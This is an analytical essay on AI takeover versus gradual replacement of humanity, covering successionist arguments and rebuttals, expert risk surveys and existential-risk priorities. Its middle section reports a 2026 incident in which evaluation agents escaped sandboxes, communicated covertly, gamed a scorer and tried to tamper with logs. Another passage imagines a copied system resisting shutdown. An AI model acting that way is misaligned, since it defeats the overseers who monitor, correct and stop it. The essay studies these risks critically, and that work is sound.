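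One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked why AI shouldn't carry the flame if it could take it much further. The audience applauded loudly.

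Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he hoped that AI would learn to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though he accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be all right if no humans survived. AI systems learn from human writing, so in his view the human spirit would live on in them. Other guests were transhumanists, who want technology to give people longer lives and better brains, and eventually to let them upload their minds.

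The promise of anonymity probably made people franker, but it also means that readers can't tell how senior this researcher was or whether his colleagues agree with him. Attending the event didn't imply agreement, as Carson's speech shows. Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list is some evidence of influence, but the guests were self-selected, so it can't show how common the view is. Some of her other evidence is weaker. Sam Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", sounds more like a joke than a statement of philosophy. The investor Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, but many people want technology to advance faster without wanting it to replace humans.

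### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel the clearest version of this argument, in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He calls all four clear and sure to happen. Someone who gave each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of succession at about 66%, which is high but well short of inevitable.

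The first step is true but may not be enough to support his conclusion. Rival countries have agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Advanced AI would be much harder to prohibit because it could bring great wealth and military power, but those incentives can change.

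The fourth step depends on the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because we are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans don't run the world. Physicists built the atomic bomb, for example, but politicians decided when to use it. Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that even governments often seem to be out of their citizens' control. AI systems that worked inside institutions run by people might be more like the physicists than like a rival species. That arrangement might not last, but the case for this has to rest on the earlier arguments about competition, because greater intelligence alone doesn't establish it.

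Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that succession would be good. Sutton accepts this and says succession could turn out well or badly. Death is inevitable too, but people still have good reasons to delay it and to care how it happens. Patel made a similar point about tsarist Russia, where someone who agreed that the country needed to change would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

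Believing that something is inevitable can also help make it happen. Kulveit quotes an essay by Barnett and two co-authors, which claims that people can only choose between speeding up the change themselves and leaving somebody else to start it. If the staff of every AI company believe that, each company has a reason to go ahead, and so the others will too.

### Would AI be morally better than us?

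In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Barnett and Shiller make much the same charge against attachment to the human species. A second argument for succession is that AI should take our place if its conscious lives could be better than ours. The astronomer Martin Rees holds a conditional version of this view. In "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", an episode of Faggella's podcast, he describes humanity as a stepping stone to a new kind of intelligence.

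Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who appeals to the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. It works less well against Rees, because if the machines are conscious, their lives are valuable to them too, and someone still has to decide what to do when human and machine interests conflict.

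The argument is weaker when it moves from the claim that AI would be better than us to the claim that it should replace us. Being kinder and wiser than your neighbour doesn't entitle you to her house. A morally superior AI would presumably understand this, and might refuse to displace people who wanted to stay. If it were happy to let them die out against their wishes, we would have reason to doubt its moral superiority.

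Sutton's views on how to treat AI also don't show that it should succeed humanity. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that it might be fitting to regard some of them, though not self-driving cars, as citizens. Citizens share a country with other citizens, so this is an argument for coexistence. It might still lead to succession if every copy of a system got a vote, because an AI that copied itself ten billion times could outvote humanity.

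In an essay, the research organisation Forethought offers a more careful defence of handing decisions to AI systems that pursue what is good. It accepts that the result might look alien to us, but argues that a handover only has to be better than the alternative. A future run by humans could also be far from ideal, and human values will change anyway, as Barnett argued. Forethought also suggests a deal in which present-day values govern nearby space, while AI systems use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. This would achieve most of what Faggella wants without requiring humans to die out.

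Somebody would still have to judge whether a system was good enough to trust with this, and Kulveit warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, became so attached to the characters it played that they gave the characters resources and campaigned for AI rights. Kulveit doesn't think these characters had made much progress in moral philosophy. Later systems will probably be more persuasive, so people's impression that an AI is wise will be weaker evidence unless they find another way to check it.

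### Are AI systems our descendants?

Moravec and Sutton both compare AI systems to children. The comparison is attractive because most people want their children to outlive them and don't mind if the children turn out cleverer. Sutton says people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them, or as outsiders and be horrified. But if seeing them as offspring is only a choice, making that choice gives people no new reason to think AI should succeed humanity.

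Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, distinguishes descent from displacement. She would accept descendants who differed from us as we differ from the apes we evolved from. She then imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees are responsible for the llamas' existence, but the llamas are not their descendants. AI systems seem to fall between the two cases. They have no human ancestors, but unlike the llamas they learn from their creators' writing. Whether that makes them family is unclear, though the AI researcher at the symposium relied heavily on the idea. Libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would feel that humanity had survived if only its libraries did.

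Even if AIs were humanity's children, that wouldn't be enough to justify handing them power. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. The family comparison also overlooks humanity's biological descendants, who will exist too unless they die out or are never born. A parent would usually need a very good reason to leave everything to her cleverest child and nothing to the others.

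Merging with AI would solve part of this problem, because the successors would once have been people. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with it successfully. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merge would also end the species, because everyone would become a digital mind. This probably reads too much into his words. Altman said he would love to upload his own brain, but he also counted brain implants and close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging, and he could want humans and AI to be on "one team" without wanting them to be one species. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* argues more generally that uploads would be a new species, because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly. It also expects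 that only a small number of rich people would get to upload and would own the computers. The article notes that Altman has more recently said he wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that digital beings should supersede our species, even when its advocates don't propose killing anyone. These advocates accept terminal extinction, the end of *Homo sapiens*, as long as there are successors. Torres also distrusts promises of coexistence, because beings far more powerful than us might see no reason to keep us around. On this view, someone who is indifferent to human survival could help bring about the same result as someone who wants humans gone. The warning about consequences is fair, but the label makes it easy to forget how much advocates disagree. Hanson's pensioners, for example, are a very different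 hope from the symposium researcher's empty world.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in his essay he mostly asks why it might spread. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will outdo them at work they love, yet they grew up believing that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions by presenting AI as humanity's rightful heir, which makes the engineer a hero with nothing to mourn.

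Kulveit expects the ideology to form from ideas that are already popular. Some make humanity look bad, such as guilt about how people treat animals and the environment. Others come from civil rights movements and make defending humans sound like bigotry. AI systems could also spread these ideas. A chatbot character that claims to be conscious may persuade its users to protect it and copy it elsewhere, whereas companies train their products to seem harmless and content. Kulveit thinks the result may be softer talk of "partnership" between humans and AI, but he is unsure of the overall effect.

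One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write almost the same essay about AI safety. This seems right, since believing that AI may kill everyone can also make people feel heroic if their job is to prevent it. Kulveit conceded that he could have used several ideologies as examples. Another commenter defended the essay as a brilliant account of how people come to want humanity replaced.

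If Kulveit's theory is right, the tension should be strongest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be more common among them than among, say, chemists. A survey could check this, although a difference wouldn't prove him right, because people who already liked the idea of digital successors may have been more likely to go into AI.

### Who has agreed to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his four steps, in which power moves to AI systems whatever anybody wants. People could still influence the details, but the shift itself wouldn't really be voluntary.

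Kulveit objects to successionism partly on grounds of consent. He claims that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. Samuel thinks the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant. Both are very likely right, but these are judgements, not survey results, and survey answers would depend a lot on how the question was worded. Someone who would vote against "replacing humanity with AI" might not object to great-grandchildren with digital brains. Kulveit also allows that a wiser future humanity might decide to hand over to AI after careful thought. He complains that successionists defend this possibility and then treat it as support for whatever kind of succession is likely to happen by default.

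*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a commentary in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that AI companies ask for consent too late. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models, but nobody asked them whether the company should build such systems. The commentary followed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and that he has consistently called for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. The commentary's claim that he is trying to replace people is unfair as a description of his aims, because building AI isn't the same as choosing succession. Its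 point about timing is better, because if the technology makes succession much more likely, people who vote after it exists will have fewer options.

It is also unclear how much agreement would be enough. A woman can decide to upload her own mind or leave her savings to an AI, but she can't decide for her neighbours that AI systems will run their courts. If everyone alive voted on whether humanity should die out, and 60% were in favour, more than three billion people would have voted against it. A majority can reasonably set the minority's taxes, but few people think it could forbid them to have children. Forethought's deal would need much less agreement, because those who voted no could keep their land and their families. But they would have to trust the AI systems to honour the deal after humanity had lost the power to enforce it.

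A handover to AI that people had really chosen would differ from both main scenarios. It would meet the broad definition of replacement, but it wouldn't be a takeover, because no AI system would be acting against human control. It would also have a different cause from the displacement story, in which company directors would have welcomed an agreement to stop the process but failed to reach one. People who wanted succession could use that kind of agreement to carry it out, and well-aligned AI systems would help them because people had asked them to.

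The choice might also belong to very few people. An engineer at an AI company who decided that its latest system was a worthy successor could copy it onto computers that nobody else knew how to reach. She would regard this as a handover, but if the system then resisted attempts to switch it off, the rest of humanity would have lost control of it, even though it had never tried to escape. A security team watching for misbehaviour by the AI could easily miss this, because a colleague with a valid password would be copying the files.

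## What evidence is there for each, and how likely do experts think they are?

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into a real company, giving researchers a large example of AI systems acting beyond their authority. No comparable event exists for replacement, which would appear, if at all, as a slow change in ordinary statistics about jobs, budgets and who makes decisions.

### The July 2026 breach

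OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model that carries out tasks by itself, ran in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got online. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

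The agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the evaluation, Fortune (2026) reported. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident with Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack,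 according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language page on the report. One agent decided that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part, but this didn't stop the others.

The breach supports one step of the takeover argument fairly well. The agents had a narrow goal, and they acquired access and a covert channel because both helped them reach it. The attempt to change the logs is probably the most worrying detail, because people rely on logs to detect other misbehavior. Human oversight was also poor. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

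The breach is much weaker evidence that AI systems would seize lasting power. The goal of getting a good score ends with the evaluation, and these findings include no plan by the agents to keep running afterwards or to gain influence over people. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company stopped them and reconstructed what they had done. On the scale Uuk and colleagues cite, the breach looks like a bounded loss of control at most.

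There is some dispute about how far the breach reflects products in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the claim is hypothetical, and OpenAI had just missed several warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders know less about the weeks before. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

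METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody has published the total number of comparable runs, so the rate of such incidents is unknown. Thirty escapes would be alarming if there had been a thousand runs, but might mean that safeguards nearly always work if there had been a billion.

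### How much work people have handed over

AI companies have gone furthest in delegating their own work to AI. Their research staff hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, while the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that took seconds. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

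Researchers who delegate coding still decide what to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a test closer to that decision, in which Anthropic compared its researchers with Claude at choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that this model made them about four times as productive, which is likely an overestimate.

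Outside the AI industry, delegation is widespread but shallower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,000 American adults, and one in five full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do. Another 15% said it had given them new tasks. Wilkins, in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, takes this as a sign that displacement is outpacing augmentation. The poll can't show that, because it counts people rather than hours of work. A worker who no longer types up meeting notes has lost a task to AI, but she may spend the time saved on the rest of her job.

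In a May 2026 poll by Rainie and Anderson, 65% of American adults said they had used a chatbot in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (*Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

People may not be good judges of their own dependence on AI, though. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports the results of a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025. About 56% feared losing the ability to think for themselves, but only about a fifth of that group said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow. Among people who weren't worried, about a third said they would. Overall, roughly a quarter of the population would struggle, and more than half of those people weren't worried about dependence.

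*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as Claude encouraging a user's false beliefs or making a personal moral judgement for them, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. At one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 such conversations daily. Transcripts also can't show whether the user acted on the advice.

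### When delegation becomes lost influence

Two cities could use the same AI system to decide 95% of their property tax assessments. In the first, officials rework a random sample every month, residents can appeal to a person who has time to read the file, and the city could return to manual assessment within weeks. In the second, the city has dismissed its assessors, another AI system handles appeals, and the council hasn't rejected a recommendation in six years. Both cities would get the same score in a survey of AI adoption, but the people of the first still control their tax system.

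Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating to AI doesn't by itself show that people have been disempowered, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, their own agency weakens, they lose any realistic means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Figures on chatbot use and automated coding cover at most the beginning of that sequence.

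Attempts to reverse replacement would provide better evidence. Wilkins mentions Klarna, a financial technology firm that replaced staff with AI and had to hire people back after 11 months. That counts against replacement, at least for now. But Klarna could rehire because people who knew the work were still looking for jobs. If most firms had replaced their staff twenty years earlier, there might have been nobody to hire.

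Public reluctance to use AI at work is weaker evidence against displacement than it may appear. In the YouGov survey, about three-quarters of people rated AI at least as good as humans at research, but for most tasks a majority didn't want it involved in their own jobs. Their reluctance would matter a great deal if each person could decide independently, but in the displacement story, competition leads directors to let staff go even when they would rather keep them.

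There is good evidence for the start of a replacement scenario and very little for its later stages. The same is broadly true of takeover. AI agents have broken rules to reach a goal, but they have not shown that they could disempower humanity.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. Respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the survey randomly assigned them different versions of the question.

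| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Subtracting the second row from the first doesn't give the risk of replacement, even if the first is treated as the total risk and the second as the risk of a takeover. The difference between the means is minus 3.2 percentage points, and a probability can't be negative. If people fail to control advanced AI and die out, then AI advances have contributed to their extinction, so the second figure should never be higher than the first. The second figure was also higher in 2022, at 20.5% against 15.7%.

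The 2023 gap is unlikely to be chance. Using the standard deviations of 23 and 26 points that Grace and colleagues report, the standard error of the difference is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors wide. The likeliest explanation is that naming a particular way for things to go wrong makes it easier to imagine. Effects like this can be enormous. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

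Even consistent answers wouldn't isolate replacement, because the questions' wording doesn't match the two scenarios. Suppose a researcher gives takeover 8%, replacement 5%, and deliberate misuse of AI by people 3%, so she answers 16% to the general question. If she thinks replacement would be a failure of control, as Bengio does, she answers 13% to the control question, and the 3-point gap is all misuse. If she thinks only of AI systems that resist people, she answers 8%, and the 8-point gap combines replacement with misuse. Readers of the survey couldn't tell which she meant.

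The version with a deadline doesn't solve this either. It asks about severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and in the displacement scenario disempowerment would come generations before extinction. People who fear displacement therefore might not give a much lower figure for the next 100 years, even though extinction would take centuries. The mean was only 1.8 points lower than without a deadline, which could be due to chance. AI Impacts uses the deadline version to set a minimum for the overall risk. Its *FAQ* explains that if the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% within a century, it must be at least 5% for all time.

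The format of the question also matters. When the survey asked people to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was only 9%. That mean should arguably have been higher than 16%, because this question assumed that human-level AI would arrive. Perhaps people give smaller numbers when they have to leave room for the good outcomes.

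Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey frames its questions about extinction. The wording clearly affects the answers, but that doesn't show that the true risk is lower than they suggest. The wording is a bigger problem for anyone trying to separate takeover from replacement, because the general question doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Two researchers who both answered 10% might have had different futures in mind.

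### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its next round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but it had collected the answers in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face breach. The response rate was about 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% on the general wording, up from 5%, and a mean of 18.3%, up from 16.2%.

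Concern rose between 2023 and 2024, but by far less than the doubling of the median suggests. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group changes its mind. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, the figure was 51% across all three wordings, just enough to put the median at 10%. The combined mean was 18.2%, compared with about 16.6% when the 2023 answers are combined in the same way.

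The researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 77% thought large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% said the same of authoritarian control and growing inequality. Only 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The first three might contribute to gradual disempowerment, but they are also serious problems in their own right, so someone could worry about them without having a view on human extinction.

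The researchers were evenly split on the speed of development, with 34% wanting it faster over the next five years and 34% wanting it slower. By November 2026, another survey had found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend, though the events of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

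### Newer estimates

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought its work was too dangerous, and several well-known researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, as reported in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a similar figure from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two much higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

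| Person | Chance of human extinction from AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% | Potentially within a decade |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | None given |
| Williams | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years |

These people disagree more than the percentages suggest, because their estimates cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, whereas 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Journalists are also more likely to report a researcher who expects everyone to die than one who doesn't, so these views are not a representative sample.

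The deadlines rule out replacement almost completely, which the AI Impacts questions can't do. Humanity couldn't die out from low birth rates in ten years, and even Critch, who expects a fairly quick version of industrial dehumanization, thinks it could take until 2050. Hubinger's and Williams's figures must therefore be almost entirely about takeover or people misusing AI. Irving's could include any cause. Christiano gave no number but was more specific about the cause. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

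Larger expert studies have mostly covered disasters short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were among the five risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm. Both also appear in accounts of replacement, although replacement would take far longer than five years.

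In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks forecasters' accuracy, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the question and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the chances are worryingly high. The question covers a takeover that killed a billion people but not a replacement in which everybody died of old age, so even a perfectly accurate forecast would leave out that kind of replacement.

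Some experts reject attempts to estimate these risks at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a pandemic virus, because every step depends on the right sequence, temperature and surroundings. Xing's objection weakens the case for one route to extinction but doesn't apply to replacement. Khlaaf's applies even more strongly to replacement, since no one alive today could check a forecast about the year 2500.

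None of these studies included a separate question about the probability of replacement. A better survey would have each respondent give one total probability and then divide it among takeover, human misuse, replacement without any AI resistance, and everything else. The answers would still be guesses, but each respondent's parts would add up to the total.

### Observations that would favour one scenario

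An observation helps to separate the scenarios only if it is much more likely on the way to one than on the way to the other. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if heading for takeover)/*P*(observation if heading for replacement)

In an example with invented figures, takeover and replacement start out equally likely, and governments then come to delegate most routine decisions to AI. If this is 80% likely on the way to a takeover and 90% likely on the way to a replacement, the odds of takeover against replacement barely move, to about 0.9 to 1. If instead an AI system blocks an attempt to remove it from a power grid, and this is 40% likely on the way to a takeover but 2% likely on the way to a replacement, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of takeover. Much of the news about AI resembles the first case, because better models and wider use make both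 scenarios more plausible without favouring either.

| Observation | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold on to access or computers after their task has ended | Takeover | The task no longer explains what they are doing |
| Systems follow rules in tests but break them when they detect no test | Takeover | Their good behaviour may be a way of getting deployed |
| A ministry tries to remove an AI system, and the system interferes | Takeover | It is acting against human control |
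| A ministry tries to remove an obedient AI system, but nobody else can do the work | Replacement | People have lost the ability without any resistance |
| Public services get worse while the state grows richer from taxes on AI companies | Replacement | The state may no longer need its citizens to be productive |
| Most people use AI every week | Neither | Both scenarios can begin this way |

The two rows about ministries matter most because they describe what happens when people try to take something back from AI. Such attempts have mostly succeeded so far, which is evidence against either scenario being far advanced. Failures would be much evidence about the whole world only if they happened repeatedly and in important institutions, since a single ministry may be short of accountants just because it pays badly.

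The relative likelihood of the two scenarios also depends on how fast AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which expects an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) in 2027. If these forecasts are right, a sudden takeover becomes more likely relative to replacement, because AI systems could become far more capable than people long before birth rates or property ownership had changed much. Slow progress would favour replacement, but less strongly, because takeovers can also be slow.

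A fall in incidents would be harder to interpret. Developers might have solved the problem, in which case people would probably trust AI with more, and replacement would become the greater worry. Or the systems might have become better at hiding what they did. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and more capable ones might leave none.

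## Does the difference change what existential-risk research should put first?

Under Bostrom's maxipok principle, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In 2003 he wrote that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

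The argument depends mostly on how much of the future would be lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilisation could last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Reaching that future ten years late would lose a hundred-millionth of it, while an asteroid that killed everyone would destroy all of it. Lowering the chance of the asteroid by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million extra years of civilisation.

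This reasoning assumes that nothing comes after the catastrophe. After a takeover or a replacement, AI systems could use the same billion years, so the long-run loss is only the difference between their future and ours. MacAskill drew this conclusion in the comments on Hutchinson's post about longtermists' changing priorities, writing that AI safety "is about who we want to guide the future". He expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity.

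People who follow maxipok can still put takeover first, because an existential catastrophe doesn't have to involve extinction. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces Forethought's essays on improving the future, counts disempowerment by a "valueless" superintelligence as a failure to survive, even if humans stay alive. But unlike the case for preventing an asteroid impact, this reasoning depends on a view about how valuable the machines' future would be.

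### Four aims

Participants in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate, discussed whether it is better to reduce the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out or to improve the futures in which it survives. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work counts as improving those futures, although people usually present it as preventing extinction. He suggested considering four aims instead.

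| Aim | In a takeover | In a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A future at all: some Earth-originating intelligent life carries on | Not at stake, unless the AI later breaks down | Not at stake, unless the AI later breaks down |
| Better human futures: the futures that people control go better | Matters if people avoid the takeover | Matters if people keep their place |
| Better AI futures: the futures that AI controls go better | Influence what the AI would do after winning | Influence which systems people hand their work to |
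| More human futures: people are more likely to stay in control | Stop AI systems from seizing power | Stop people from gradually losing their influence |

Preventing either scenario therefore mainly serves the aim of making human futures more likely. If a small group used obedient AI to displace everyone else, people would still be in control, so preventing that would serve the aim of making human futures better.

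Making AI futures better is the least familiar aim. MacAskill's example is making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better even if it has killed everyone, and he thinks there is very little interest in this. The aim is probably easier to pursue in a replacement, because people keep choosing which systems to build and buy for a long time. In a takeover, they would have to influence the AI's goals beforehand, despite having failed to make it safe.

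Securing any future at all mostly means preventing dangers other than AI. Mogensen told the symposium that an engineered pandemic may be the most important of these, because he doubts that another species would evolve a technological culture after ours. MacAskill is more hopeful that one would. In March 2025 he gave a 1–5% chance that this century would put Earth on a path to total extinction. In May 2026 he gave a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. The two questions differ slightly, and he offered both figures as rough guesses.

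Some participants didn't accept that AI systems would count as survivors. Tremlett, who had set the question, said that a world with no humans and many non-conscious AI systems would be one of the key extinction scenarios. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% without a well-enforced moratorium. For both of them, takeover could count as a threat to there being a future at all. The label matters less if people state how good they expect the AI's future to be.

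### How much is at stake

Let a human-led future be worth 1 and an empty one 0. If AI inherits the world with probability *p*, and its future is worth a fraction *v* of a human-led one, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *v*)

Total extinction with probability *q* has an expected loss of *q*, because it leaves nothing. The two expected losses are equal when *v* = 1 − *q*/*p*. The table uses invented figures of 10% for *p* and 1% for *q*, and gives each loss as a share of a human-led future.

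| Value of the AI's future (*v*) | Expected loss from AI inheriting | Expected loss from total extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as good as a human-led future | 0% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0, worth nothing | 10% | 1% |
| −0.5, worse than nothing | 15% | 1% |

Someone who thinks the machines would do at least 90% as well as people should worry more about total extinction than about replacement, even though total extinction is ten times less likely. If the chance of total extinction were 5% instead, the two losses would be equal at *v* = 0.5.

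If *v* = 0, a world inherited by AI is exactly as bad as an empty one, and the difference between human extinction and total extinction no longer affects priorities. The risk from AI is then ten times as large only because it is ten times as likely. This is close to the traditional picture, in which an AI that feels nothing fills the universe with paperclips.

If *v* is negative, the machines' world contains more bad than good, perhaps because most of the machines suffer, and an empty world would be better. A device that would destroy every computer and every living thing if AI ever took over would then improve the long-run outcome. But if *v* is positive, the same device would turn a partial loss into a complete one. Few people would want to build it based on a guess about *v*.

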